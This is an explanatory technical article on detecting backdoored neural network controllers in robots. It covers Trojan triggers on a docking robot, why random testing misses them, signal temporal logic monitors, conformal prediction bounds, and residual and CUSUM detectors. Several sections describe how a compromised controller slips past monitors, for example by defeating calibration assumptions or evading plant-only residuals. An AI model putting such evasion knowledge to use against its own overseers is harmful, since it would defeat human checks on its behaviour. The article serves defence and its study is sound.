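# Runtime monitoring and formal verification as defences against compromised neural network controllers

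## Neural controllers and what it means for one to be compromised

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a machine such as a robot. It takes in the robot's current state or raw sensor readings and outputs a command, such as a speed for each wheel. Roboticists also call the controller a "policy". A compromised controller is one that someone has altered so that it misbehaves under chosen conditions and works normally otherwise. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, or Trojan, and the input condition that sets it off is called the trigger.

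Defences fall into two broad types. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the robot while it operates and raises an alarm when a check fails. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property, such as "the robot never touches the wall", holds for every input or state in a stated set. Engineers developed both mainly to catch accidental errors, so it is unclear how well they work against sabotage.

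So far, the threat has been mostly confined to the laboratory. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a multi-year programme at the US intelligence research agency IARPA, that hidden triggers have not yet been found in the wild. They add that this does not guarantee safety, since the incentive to plant a trigger grows as neural networks spread into important equipment.

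### The control loop

A robot runs in a loop: sensors measure, the controller computes a command, the motors carry it out, the robot moves, and the next measurement reflects the movement. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, put the loop into two equations:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k, r_k).$$

Here $k$ counts time steps, $x_k$ is the state (such as position, heading and speed), $u_k$ is the command, $w_k$ is a disturbance such as a slipping wheel, and $r_k$ is a reference, such as the place the robot should reach. The function $f$ describes the plant, which is the control engineering term for the physical system (here the wheels, motors and body), and the function $\pi$ is the controller. Sensors often measure only part of the state, with some noise, and the controller then has to use that measurement instead of $x_k$.

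The compromises considered here change the controller $\pi$ but not the physical dynamics $f$. Because the wheels still obey the same physics, a defender can rely on $f$ when checking the controller's behaviour.

A real robot runs several loops at once, at different speeds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for a quadrotor drone: object detection runs about 30 times a second, a 3D map updates twice a second, a trajectory planner runs 10 times a second and a flight controller 200 times. A monitor that checks every command from that flight controller has 5 milliseconds for each one, which rules out some methods.

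Designers use a neural network for $\pi$ because a controller is hard to write by hand when the inputs are camera images or a dozen sensors of different kinds. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a learned controller as one that maps sensor data directly to motor commands, where training shapes everything in between. The training signal can come from an expert's example or from a reward.

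Imitation learning fits a network to a record of what an expert does. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network is trained on pairs of state and command to output the expert's command for each state. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, trained their unaltered controller this way. They had a simple hand-written controller drive a simulated two-wheeled robot to 200 random targets and logged about 100,000 records, one every 0.2 seconds. A four-layer network then learned to turn five numbers (the robot's position and heading, and the target's coordinates) into two wheel speeds. On a test path, the network's accumulated tracking error was 57.84, about 5% worse than the original controller's 54.82, which is a typical loss for this method. The expert can also be a person, or a slow optimising controller whose commands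 the network reproduces in a fraction of the time. Imitation is also central to training vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions and can also carry backdoors.

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a score. The network tries commands, usually in simulation first, receives a reward $r(x_k, u_k)$ after each, and training adjusts it to make the expected total

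$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(x_k, u_k)\right]$$

as large as possible, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. To teach a cart to balance a pole, for example, the designer rewards an upright pole and a cart that stays within its track. This needs a great deal of trial and error, and Schoellig and colleagues list the safety guarantees of the basic method as "none intrinsic". A designer can reward safe behaviour, but nothing in the algorithm forces the finished network to respect a limit.

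Either way, the result is a set of numbers. The small cloned controller above has about 100,000 weights (calculated from its layer sizes), and no engineer can read them the way she would read code.

### Faulty, deceived or altered

A robot that does something wrong may have a controller that is flawed but not compromised. For example, its training may never have covered a particular situation, and the network may extrapolate badly there. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, excludes such design and implementation flaws because no adversary is involved.

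The controller may also be sound but receive false data. In what the taxonomy calls an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input at the time of use and leaves the network untouched. Researchers have used such attacks to make image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The remedy is to protect the input with better sensors and cross-checks between them, or to use a network that tolerates small perturbations.

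An altered controller returns the wrong command even when the sensor readings are correct, so cross-checking the sensors does not reveal the fault. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks in the literature need control over both the training data and the later inputs, since in image classification somebody has to put the trigger into the picture. When the trigger is a place on the floor, the robot drives there in the course of its work, and the attacker need not be nearby.

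These distinctions are harder to draw in practice. Reese and colleagues found that networks pick up "natural Trojans", shortcuts from the training data that an attacker could exploit just like a planted trigger. For example, a network that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them. An operator whose robot freezes in one spot therefore can't tell from the freezing alone whether the cause is sabotage or a poor training set. The difference hardly affects a monitor that checks the robot's motion, because the motion is wrong in both cases. It matters a good deal for what the operator does next, because retraining with the same supplier is a sensible response to a poor training set but a terrible one to sabotage.

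A network can be altered at almost any stage from training to use on the robot. The training data may come from outside, or a contractor with full control over the code may do the training. The operator may download a ready-made network, and a remote update may replace a good network with a bad one years later. Signing model files and checking the signatures catches a swap along the way, but not an alteration that the supplier made before signing. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence for networks trained by reinforcement learning, assumes a defender who can only download the finished network or outsource its training, and who lacks the resources to retrain it. That seems to describe anyone who buys a robot rather than building one. In February 2026, Younesi and colleagues showed the effect of a compromised controller in simulation, on a wheeled robot that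 followed its route normally and then either froze or suddenly sped up at its charging station.

### A robot that docks

Their set-up, a little simplified, makes a good test case for every defence. A robot works on a floor of 400 by 400 cm and docks at the point (350, 350). When it faces the dock, its speed is 0.2 per second times its distance $d$ from the dock, and it receives a new command every 0.2 seconds. Each step therefore removes 4% of the remaining distance:

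$$d_{k+1} = d_k - 0.2 \times 0.2 \times d_k = 0.96\, d_k.$$

A robot that starts 200 cm from the dock sets off at 40 cm per second and keeps slowing as it approaches. After about 15 seconds it is 10 cm away and moving at 2 cm per second.

A square zone of 20 by 20 cm surrounds the dock. Outside it, the altered controller gives the same commands as the healthy one. Inside it, the altered controller has one of two faults. A further fault affects where the robot goes in the first place.

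- Fault A: the robot stops. On a straight approach it halts about 10 cm short of the dock, doesn't charge, and in the end runs flat.
- Fault B: the controller commands ten times the normal speed. About 10 cm out, the command jumps from 2 to 20 cm per second between one step and the next.
- Fault C: the robot drives competently to the wrong goal. It slows down as it should and settles neatly, at a point where nobody sent it.

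In the idealised arithmetic, Fault B makes the robot close 40% of the remaining distance per step instead of 4%, so it reaches the dock sooner without overshooting. The danger comes from what the arithmetic leaves out, such as the robot's mass, the lag in its motors, and the hard object or person it is approaching. The robot's speed of 20 cm per second would be correct at 100 cm from the dock, and is wrong here only because of where the robot is.

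Fault C is harder still. Every single command is one that a healthy controller would give, for a different errand.

### Why testing is a weak defence

The obvious way to look for such a fault is to test the controller in many random situations. The zone covers 400 of the floor's 160,000 square centimetres, or 0.25%. If each test puts the robot at a uniformly random point and checks the command there, the chance that $n$ tests all miss the zone is $(1-0.0025)^n$, which is about 8% for 1,000 tests. Roughly 1,200 tests give a 95% chance of hitting the zone at least once.

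Now suppose the fault also needs the robot to face within a particular 10-degree window and to be heading for one particular goal out of 100. The chance per test falls to

$$p = 0.0025 \times \frac{10}{360} \times \frac{1}{100} \approx 6.9 \times 10^{-7},$$

about one in 1.4 million. A 95% chance of a hit now takes $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ tests, which is about 4.3 million. With a physical robot and a minute per test, that is more than eight years without a break.

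A computer can query a small network 4.3 million times without much trouble, so this much testing is feasible for a controller with five inputs, provided the tester has some standard for which commands count as wrong. It quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. Adding a battery reading, with a trigger that needs one value in a hundred, raises the figure to 430 million, and with camera images as input there is no sensible way to count. Uniformly random testing is also a poor way to test a docking robot. Any routine docking test ends inside the zone, so it would find the simple version of fault A or B on the first try. The version that also depends on heading and goal would go undetected unless the test happened to use the heading and goal that trigger it.

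Tests should concentrate on the places where the robot actually works, but even then they cover only a sample of situations, which is why Reese and colleagues describe Trojans as dormant during normal testing. A runtime monitor does not have to search through possible situations because it judges only the robot's current one, while a proof covers every situation in the stated set.

### What a defender can see, and how to score a detector

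A defender can examine four things: the robot's motion, the commands sent to its motors, the network's internal activity, and the network's weights. A ceiling camera or the wheel sensors can record the motion without help from the network's supplier. A program can read each command before the motors act on it, in time to stop a bad one. Observing the internal activity, meaning the values the artificial neurons take as the network computes each command, requires access to the running network. The weights stay fixed, so a defender can inspect them before the robot moves. Reese and colleagues report that statistical analysis of weights is fast and works best on small models when there is a reference set of other models to compare with, but that it degrades badly on large models. A docking controller is small, but a buyer with a single downloaded network usually has no reference set.

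Whatever its input, a detector generally produces a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has to choose. The detection rate is the share of bad runs it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good runs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Yu and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from clean runs, which sets the false alarm rate at about 5%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often the robot runs. One that docks 20 times a day would raise a false alarm about once a day. If one run in 1,000 is truly bad and the detector catches 90% of bad runs, then 1,000 runs produce about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, and the staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms. It also matters whether the rate counts runs or time steps. At five commands a second, a check that wrongly fires on 5% of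 steps raises a false alarm about every four seconds. Yu and colleagues also check each step, but they intervene only after the check fails on several steps in a row.

Waiting like that increases the detection delay, which is the time from the onset of the misbehaviour to the alarm. A delay of ten seconds does no harm for fault A, where the robot stops short, but an alarm that late would be useless for fault B. From 10 cm out, the robot covers almost 8 cm in the first three steps, so even with a delay of 0.6 seconds, the approach is nearly over when the alarm sounds.

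Many papers instead report a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three good cases score 1, 2 and 4, and two bad cases score 3 and 5, the bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. But because it covers all thresholds, a detector can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. A robot operator cares only about thresholds with very few false alarms, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a great deal there. The AUROC also doesn't measure detection delay.

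## Checking the robot's motion against written rules

Specification-based monitoring can check a robot's motion without access to its neural network. An engineer writes a specification, which states exactly what the robot must and must not do. At every time step, a program compares the robot's state trajectory (its measured positions, headings and speeds over time) with the specification. The program outputs a verdict (pass or fail) or the margin by which the robot kept or broke the rules.

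How soon the monitor can raise an alarm depends on the rule. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as driving fast near the dock, so a single measurement showing a violation is enough to raise the alarm. A progress property requires that something good happens in time, such as reaching the dock within a minute. The robot breaks this rule only when the deadline passes, so a monitor that relies on past measurements has to wait until then.

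### Signal temporal logic

Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. STL rules are built from comparisons such as $d \le 30$, where $d$ is the robot's distance from the dock in centimetres. Rules combine these comparisons using "and", "or" and "not", and use time operators to specify when they must hold. "Always" means at every moment in a window, and "eventually within $T$ seconds" means at least once in the next $T$ seconds.

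STL also gives each rule a number, the robustness score $\rho$. A large positive score means that the robot keeps the rule comfortably, a score near zero means that it comes close to breaking it, and a negative score means that it breaks it. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the standard definition, which builds the score up from the pieces:

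- The comparison $d \le 30$ scores $30 - d$.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

"If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of B's score and the negative of A's score.

A sensible safety rule for the docking robot is "always, if the robot is within 30 cm of the dock, its speed $v$ is at most 8 cm per second". At each step it scores

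$$\max(d - 30,\; 8 - v).$$

A healthy robot that starts 200 cm away has its lowest score, about 1.9, just before it crosses the 30 cm line at roughly 6 cm per second. Under fault B, the robot is 10 cm from the dock and moves at 20 cm per second. The score is $\max(-20, -12) = -12$, and the monitor can raise the alarm at that very step. (The formula compares centimetres with centimetres per second, so the number depends on the choice of units. Its sign does not.)

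The violation is brief. In the idealised arithmetic, the robot is 6 cm away and moving at 12 cm per second one step later. A step after that, it is 3.6 cm away and moving at 7.2 cm per second, which is within the limit again. A monitor that waited for three bad steps in a row to suppress false alarms would therefore miss fault B. The alarm also comes after the robot has sped up, so preventing the jump would require checking each command before the motors act on it.

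Fault A breaks no safety rule, since a stopped robot hits nothing. To catch it, the engineer needs a progress rule, such as "always, if the robot is within 10 cm of the dock, then eventually within 20 seconds it is within 1 cm". A healthy robot covers that last stretch in about 11 seconds. The robot with fault A is still standing there after 20 seconds, and the monitor can't detect the fault until then. A limit of 12 seconds would raise the alarm sooner, but a healthy robot delayed a full second by a slipping wheel would also set it off.

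The score shows that this rule is fragile. Each step removes 4% of the distance, so a robot that stops on crossing the 10 cm line is between 9.6 and 10 cm from the dock. It meets the "if" part of the rule by at most 0.4 cm, so the score lies between $-0.4$ and 0. On a diagonal approach, the robot enters the square zone at its corner, about 14 cm from the dock. If it stops there, it never comes within 10 cm, so the clock never starts and the robot passes the check.

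A better progress rule counts time from the operator's order to dock. A healthy robot needs about 30 seconds, plus the time to turn, to reach the dock from the farthest corner of the floor, so "within 1 cm of the dock within 40 seconds of the order" seems reasonable. Fault A now scores about $-9$ on a straight approach and about $-13$ on a diagonal one. The drawback is that the alarm comes later. If a robot sets off from 200 cm away and stops after 15 seconds, it stands still for another 25 seconds before the alarm.

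This version also catches fault C, which both earlier rules miss. A robot that drives neatly to the wrong place may never come within 30 cm of the dock, so the "if" parts of the earlier rules never apply and it passes with a good score. On the new rule, a robot that parks 150 cm from the dock scores $1 - 150 = -149$ once the 40 seconds are up. However, the monitor must get the goal directly from the operator's order, because a compromised controller could supply the wrong goal and the robot would pass.

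### Computing the score while the robot moves

During a run, only part of the trajectory is available, so Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval that contains every score the run could still end with. For example, under fault A on a straight approach, with the 40-second rule, the robot's best distance so far gives $-9$ once it has stopped, while reaching the dock exactly would give 1. The interval therefore stays at $[-9, 1]$ until the deadline, when it shrinks to $-9$. For a safety rule, the upper end turns negative at the first measurement that breaks the rule, so the violation is certain immediately.

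The algorithm arranges the rule as a tree, with the comparisons at the bottom and the outermost operator at the top. Each node keeps a list of the scores it still needs. When a measurement arrives, the algorithm updates the comparisons and passes the changes up the tree without recomputing the rest.

Finding the smallest or largest value in a sliding window takes the most computation. At five measurements a second, "eventually within 20 seconds" covers about 100 of them. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler had already shown in 2013 how to do this efficiently with a method by Daniel Lemire. To track the largest value, the program compares each new value with the stored ones and deletes every stored value that is smaller. Those values will leave the window before the new one does, so they can never be the largest again. The oldest value that remains is always the maximum. The program stores and removes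 each measurement only once, so the average computation per step doesn't grow with the window.

Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *MSTLO*, timed a recent implementation on a laptop. Checking a rule with an "eventually" over 100 samples nested in an "always" over 1,000 took 0.29 microseconds per measurement when the program waited for the whole window before giving a score. A version that gives only pass or fail, as early as possible, took 0.27 microseconds. Computing the full interval took 469 microseconds, because the program can rarely delete anything when intervals overlap. For a rule of the form "A until B" over 1,000 samples, computing the interval took 2.7 milliseconds, more than half of the 5 milliseconds available to the quadrotor's flight controller, and the robot's own processor may well be slower than a laptop. The early pass-or-fail version is enough for raising an alarm.

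The older program by Deshmukh and colleagues also took little computing time. They put its overhead below 1% of simulation time, although their timings for a robotics teaching lab work out at about 2% and 10% for two of the nine rules.

A progress rule can catch a fault that nobody described in advance. Thomsen and colleagues simulated an incubator and required the temperature to recover within 360 seconds whenever it fell to its minimum. They then opened the lid, an event the rule does not mention, and the monitor correctly reported a violation.

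### Forecasting a violation

When a violation could be a crash, the monitor needs to detect it before it happens. A predictive monitor forecasts the rest of the trajectory and computes the score on the forecast. Forecasts are often wrong, so the monitor also needs a bound on the error.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, obtain the bound from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any forecaster. They train a neural network to forecast the trajectory and set aside some further recorded runs, called calibration runs. For each calibration run they compute how far the forecast was too optimistic:

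$$R = \rho(\text{forecast}) - \rho(\text{what happened}).$$

They sort the $k$ errors from smallest to largest and, for a tolerated error rate $\delta$, take the error at position

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration runs and $\delta = 5\%$, $p = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the bound $C$ is the 95th smallest error. On a new run, the true score is then at least the forecast score minus $C$, with a probability of at least 95%. If $C$ is 0.5 and the forecast score is 1.9, the monitor can count on 1.4. It raises an alarm when the result is zero or less. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, $p$ exceeds $k$ and the bound is infinite.

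The rule relies on exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the 100 runs, the 99 old ones and the new one, are equally likely. The new run's error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. Independent runs of the same robot doing the same job under the same conditions are exchangeable, and the method needs no other assumption about how the errors are distributed.

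Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter, with the rule that it stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and a 5% error rate. The error stayed within the bound in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run the monitor cleared obeyed the rule. They also tested two neural network controllers that steered a simulated car through a long bend, with only 200 calibration runs for each. The bound held in 95 of 100 runs for each controller, and the monitor wrongly cleared one run of the controller trained by imitation.

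This direct method gives one number for the whole rule, so an operator can't tell which part the robot is about to break. The indirect method instead bounds the forecast error of the state at every future time step and then computes the worst score within those bounds. That shows which part of the rule is at risk of being broken, but it divides the 5% among all the steps. With the F-16's 200 steps, each gets 0.025%, and a finite bound then requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Lindemann and colleagues left the indirect method out of the car experiment because they had too little data.

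### Why the guarantee lapses when a trigger fires

The 95% guarantee applies only to runs exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a compromised controller breaks that assumption when the guarantee matters most. Suppose an engineer calibrates the monitor on a healthy robot and an attacker later replaces the controller with one that has fault B. At 10.4 cm from the dock, the robot moves at about 2 cm per second, and based on every calibration run, it should keep slowing down. The forecast score is about 6, but one step later the true score is $-12$, an error of 18 against a bound of 0.5.

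Calibrating on the compromised robot itself doesn't solve the problem. If the trigger fires in every docking run, the engineer would find the fault without a forecast, by checking the recorded runs against the rule. If it fires in one run in 1,000, the calibration set may well contain no such run. The guarantee can still formally hold, because Lindemann and colleagues prove it only on average over all runs, not for each kind of run. A monitor that is wrong on every triggered run and right on all others is wrong in 0.1% of runs, well within the permitted 5%.

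Later versions tolerate some difference between calibration and use. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, assume that the difference is at most $\varepsilon$. One measure they use is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources of runs give to the same event. With this measure their formula simplifies to

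$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

In the example with 99 runs, allowing for a shift of 2% moves the bound from the 95th to the 97th smallest error. A shift of 5% would require the 100th smallest error, but there are only 99, so the bound becomes infinite. The bound is infinite whenever $\varepsilon$ is at least $\delta$.

Zhao and colleagues tried this in a drone simulator. Their rule combined a safety part (avoid the ground and the obstacles) with a progress part (reach the goal by step 120), and the tolerated error rate was 20%. Lowering the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9 produced an estimated shift of 0.172, close to the allowance of 0.2. With 500 calibration runs, the shift-tolerant version of the direct method reached its 80% target, but the ordinary version did not. For a related rule on a swarm of five drones, the check took 0.045 seconds per run, not counting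 the forecast. A docking robot that receives a command every 0.2 seconds could run a check that fast between commands.

A change in speed of less than 2% uses up nearly all the shift the method can tolerate, so a tenfold jump is far outside its range. A run in which fault B fires is unlike any run in a healthy calibration set, so its distance from that set is close to 1 and no finite bound exists. Zhao and colleagues name an adversarial drone as a possible cause of a shift, but the shift in their case study comes from the lower speed. They also estimate $\varepsilon$ from runs under the new conditions, which a defender does not have for a trigger that nobody has found.

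Other recent methods relax the exchangeability condition but do little against sabotage. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the conditions of use, but if no run resembles the triggered behaviour, there is nothing to give weight to. Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability altogether and adjusts the bound after each error, which keeps the error rate on target in the long run. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out that this adjustment ignores how severe a violation was, and proposes a version that takes the physical consequences into account. Both versions correct the bound only after an error, when the robot may already have injured someone.

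One conformal guarantee still holds when the controller has a hidden trigger. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents a failure monitor for vision-language-action models that is calibrated only on successful runs and bounds the share of new successful runs that set off an alarm. The bound holds as long as the new successful runs still resemble the old ones. It limits only false alarms, so how many sabotaged runs the monitor catches has to be measured by experiment.

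Checking the measured motion directly is therefore more dependable than forecasting for sudden faults. It needs no calibration, and if the measurements are right, a negative score means a rule was broken, whatever the cause. A forecast helps most when trouble builds over several seconds, as when a car drifts out of its lane.

### Who writes the rules

A rule monitor catches only violations of the rules someone has written. For a diesel engine model, Deshmukh and colleagues chose two requirements after talking to the control designers, who know what normal operation looks like. In the robotics teaching lab, each rule described one known mistake in students' programs, such as a robot keeping its bumper pressed against something for five seconds. A list of known mistakes is a poor defence against a backdoor, because the owner doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is. Rules that describe the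 robot's job are more likely to catch it. For example, "Dock within 40 seconds of the order" catches faults A and C, although it describes neither.

The buyer or an independent engineer should write the rules, because a supplier who altered the controller could leave a gap that permits the altered behaviour. Wang and colleagues use software to infer STL rules from recorded runs, but if the robot was already compromised when those runs were recorded, the inferred rules may allow the fault.

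Even a well-chosen rule can miss faults if its limit is too high. The limit of 8 cm per second has to be above 6 cm per second, the speed of a healthy robot at the 30 cm line, but this makes it very loose closer in. At 10 cm, a fault could triple the robot's speed to 6 cm per second and the robot would still pass. The engineer could tighten the rule to "speed at most 0.25 per second times the distance", which allows only 2.5 cm per second at 10 cm. But to choose 0.25 she has to know that a healthy controller uses 0.2, so the rule has become a rough model of how the robot should move.

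## Comparing the robot's motion with a model

A model of the robot's motion predicts each step separately, so a monitor that uses it can be much stricter than a fixed speed limit. If the docking robot is 10 cm from the dock, a healthy controller should bring it to 9.6 cm one step later, so a measured distance of 6 cm is suspicious. The residual is the difference between the measured and predicted values. A residual-based monitor raises an alarm when the residuals are too large or stay large for too long.

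The faults a monitor can catch depend on what goes into its prediction. A prediction based only on the robot's physics is nearly useless against a compromised controller, so the monitor also needs a standard for what the controller should have commanded.

### Three residuals

In this section, $r$ stands for a residual, not for the robot's goal or the reward. The functions $f$ (the physics) and $\pi$ (the controller) are the same as before.

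- The plant residual compares the measured next state with the state that the physics predicts from the command actually sent: $r^{\text{plant}}_k = x_{k+1} - f(x_k, u_k)$.
- The controller residual compares that command with the one a trusted reference controller gives for the same state and goal: $r^{\text{ctrl}}_k = u_k - \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_k)$.
- The closed-loop residual compares the measured next state with the state that the robot would have reached under the reference controller: $r^{\text{loop}}_k = x_{k+1} - f(x_k, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_k))$.

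Adding and subtracting $f(x_k, u_k)$ shows how they are related:

$$r^{\text{loop}}_k = r^{\text{plant}}_k + \left[f(x_k, u_k) - f(x_k, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_k))\right].$$

The bracketed term is the effect of the wrong command on the motion. Under fault B, the network commands 20 cm per second when the robot is 10 cm from the dock. The motors deliver that speed, so the robot moves 4 cm in 0.2 seconds. The physics model predicts the same 4 cm from the same command, so the plant residual is zero. The reference controller would have commanded 2 cm per second, so the controller residual is 18 cm per second. Over 0.2 seconds, that puts the robot 3.6 cm from where it should be.

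This table gives the sizes of the residuals for a robot 10 cm from the dock, with two ordinary faults for comparison:

| What goes wrong | Plant residual | Controller residual | Closed-loop residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A: the network commands a stop | 0 | 2 cm/s | 0.4 cm |
| Fault B: the network commands ten times the speed | 0 | 18 cm/s | 3.6 cm |
| Weak motors deliver half the commanded speed | 0.2 cm | 0 | 0.2 cm |
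| The next distance reading is 5 cm too high | 5 cm | 0 | 5 cm |

Fault C also leaves the plant residual at zero, because the robot drives to the wrong place exactly as commanded. The other two residuals reveal the fault if the reference controller gets its goal from the operator's order.

A detector built to find false sensor readings or failing motors typically uses the plant residual, so it can miss a compromised controller completely. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes attacks on the sensors, on the actuators (motors or valves) and on the controller. A controller under attack issues commands that its control law would not give for the sensor readings it receives. A monitor therefore needs the control law to detect this kind of attack.

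The controller residual is faster, since the monitor can compute it before the motors act. The closed-loop residual doesn't require access to the commands, so a ceiling camera and a separate computer are enough, but it doesn't show whether the network or a motor is at fault. An operator who can also compute the plant residual can tell which it is, and so whether to have the robot repaired or stop trusting the network's supplier.

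### Adding up small differences

Fault B is easy to detect because a residual of 3.6 cm stands out in a single step. The 0.4 cm of fault A could be a slipping wheel. What gives it away is that it recurs at every step, and the CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum") detects such persistent differences. It keeps a running score $S$, which starts at zero:

$$S(k+1) = \max(0,\; S(k) + |r(k)| - b).$$

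The allowance $b$ is the residual that the engineer accepts as normal. Larger residuals raise the score, smaller ones lower it, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

With the closed-loop residual, $b = 0.2$ cm and a threshold of 1 cm, fault B sets off the alarm at the first step, where $S = 3.6 - 0.2 = 3.4$ cm. Under fault A, the robot stays at 10 cm while the model predicts 9.6 cm each time, so every step adds $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ cm to the score. The score reaches 1.0 cm at the fifth step and passes the threshold at the sixth, so the alarm comes after 1.2 seconds. With the rule "dock within 40 seconds of the order", the same robot stood still for 25 seconds before the alarm.

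The test also catches a fault that the 8 cm per second speed limit missed. If the network triples the robot's speed at 10 cm, the robot moves 1.2 cm instead of 0.4 cm, and the residual is 0.8 cm. The score is 0.6 after one step and 1.1 after two, so the alarm comes after 0.4 seconds.

These figures assume perfect measurements. Suppose instead that noise pushes a healthy robot's residual to 0.4 cm in a random quarter of the steps and leaves it at zero in the rest. The average residual is then 0.1 cm, below the allowance, so the score usually falls back to zero. But occasionally enough noisy steps come close together to set off a false alarm. For noise this simple, the average time before a false alarm can be calculated exactly, and it is 2,172 steps, or about seven minutes of driving.

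Doubling the threshold to 2 cm raises the time between false alarms to about 530,000 steps, or 30 hours, but the alarm for fault A then comes after about 2.2 seconds instead of 1.2. Each extra 0.2 cm of threshold delays that alarm by one step and roughly triples the time between false alarms. This is a very good trade when the robot is standing still, but less good when the fault ends in a collision. Real wheels tend to slip several times in a row on the same wet patch, so the engineer should count false alarms on real runs rather than rely on a formula.

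She could raise the allowance $b$ instead. With $b = 0.3$ cm and the old threshold of 1 cm, the alarm for fault A also takes 2.2 seconds. But the monitor would never raise an alarm for a residual that stayed below 0.3 cm. It therefore makes sense to set $b$ only a little above the average residual of a healthy robot and to control false alarms mainly with the threshold.

### Experiments on drones and ground vehicles

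The best evidence for the closed-loop residual comes from Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018). *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* fits equations, called control invariants, that hold as long as the vehicle and its controller both work properly. For a quadrotor, the equations take the target angle and predict the angle the drone will reach. They don't include the motor command, so the prediction covers the drone and its controller together.

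The model's coefficients are those that best fitted recordings of 20 missions flown or driven with each vehicle, as found with standard software. During operation, the monitor squares the difference between the predicted and measured values and averages it over a window of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the vehicle. If the average stays below a threshold until the window ends, the monitor resets and starts again from the measured state.

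Choi and colleagues tested eleven combinations of vehicle and control program, with four real vehicles and the rest simulated. The monitor detected every attack in 20 missions per combination, after 0.2 seconds on average, and slowed the control program by less than 2.3%. It raised no false alarms in another 20 normal missions per combination. With 220 normal missions in total, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence bound). At that rate, a robot that docks 20 times a day would have a false alarm about every four days.

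Most of these attacks falsified sensor readings or motor signals, but one resembles a compromised controller. Choi and colleagues took a real quadrotor in mid-flight and changed a control gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error, by a factor of six. The quadrotor then flew in a circle and gradually lost its balance. The motors carried out every command, so a plant residual would have stayed small. The closed-loop monitor took 1.1 seconds to raise the alarm, compared with 0.1 seconds for a false gyroscope reading on the same drone, because a wrong gain takes time to affect the motion.

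Another of their tests suggests that the method can detect an altered controller. They fitted the equations to a quadrotor running one control program, then applied them to the same quadrotor running a different one. The predictions were clearly off, although the drone's body and motors were the same. Choi and colleagues wanted to show that each vehicle needs its own equations, but the result also means that replacing a controller changes how the vehicle moves.

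Neither test involved a neural network with a hidden trigger. Choi and colleagues also insert their monitor into the control program, which they assume the attacker cannot reach. A supplier who can alter the controller could remove such a monitor, so a defence against a compromised controller has to run on separate hardware.

Two years later, *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) improved the use of a plant residual to detect false sensor readings. It replaced the general linear equations with the known physics of the vehicle (twelve equations for a quadrotor) and learned only quantities such as mass and drag factor from recorded flights. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy measurements, predicts the next readings from the commands sent to the rotors. A CUSUM test then adds up the residuals.

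On a drone with a falsified gyroscope, the new monitor caught nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%. The team's own version of Choi and colleagues' method had a false alarm rate of about 40% at a similar detection rate. The monitor used 5.4% of processor time on the drone and about 2.3% on a small autonomous car. In simulation, a sudden gust set off false alarms because the controller compensated for wind that the model didn't include. Adding a wind sensor to the simulation prevented these false alarms.

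SAVIOR is therefore the better method for detecting false sensor readings, but the wrong one for detecting compromised controllers, because it predicts the robot's motion from the commands actually sent. Quinonez and colleagues write that if the software were compromised, their monitor would have to read every sensor directly and be the only module allowed to send commands to the rotors. This would protect the monitor from tampering, but the monitor would still have no standard for what the controller should have commanded.

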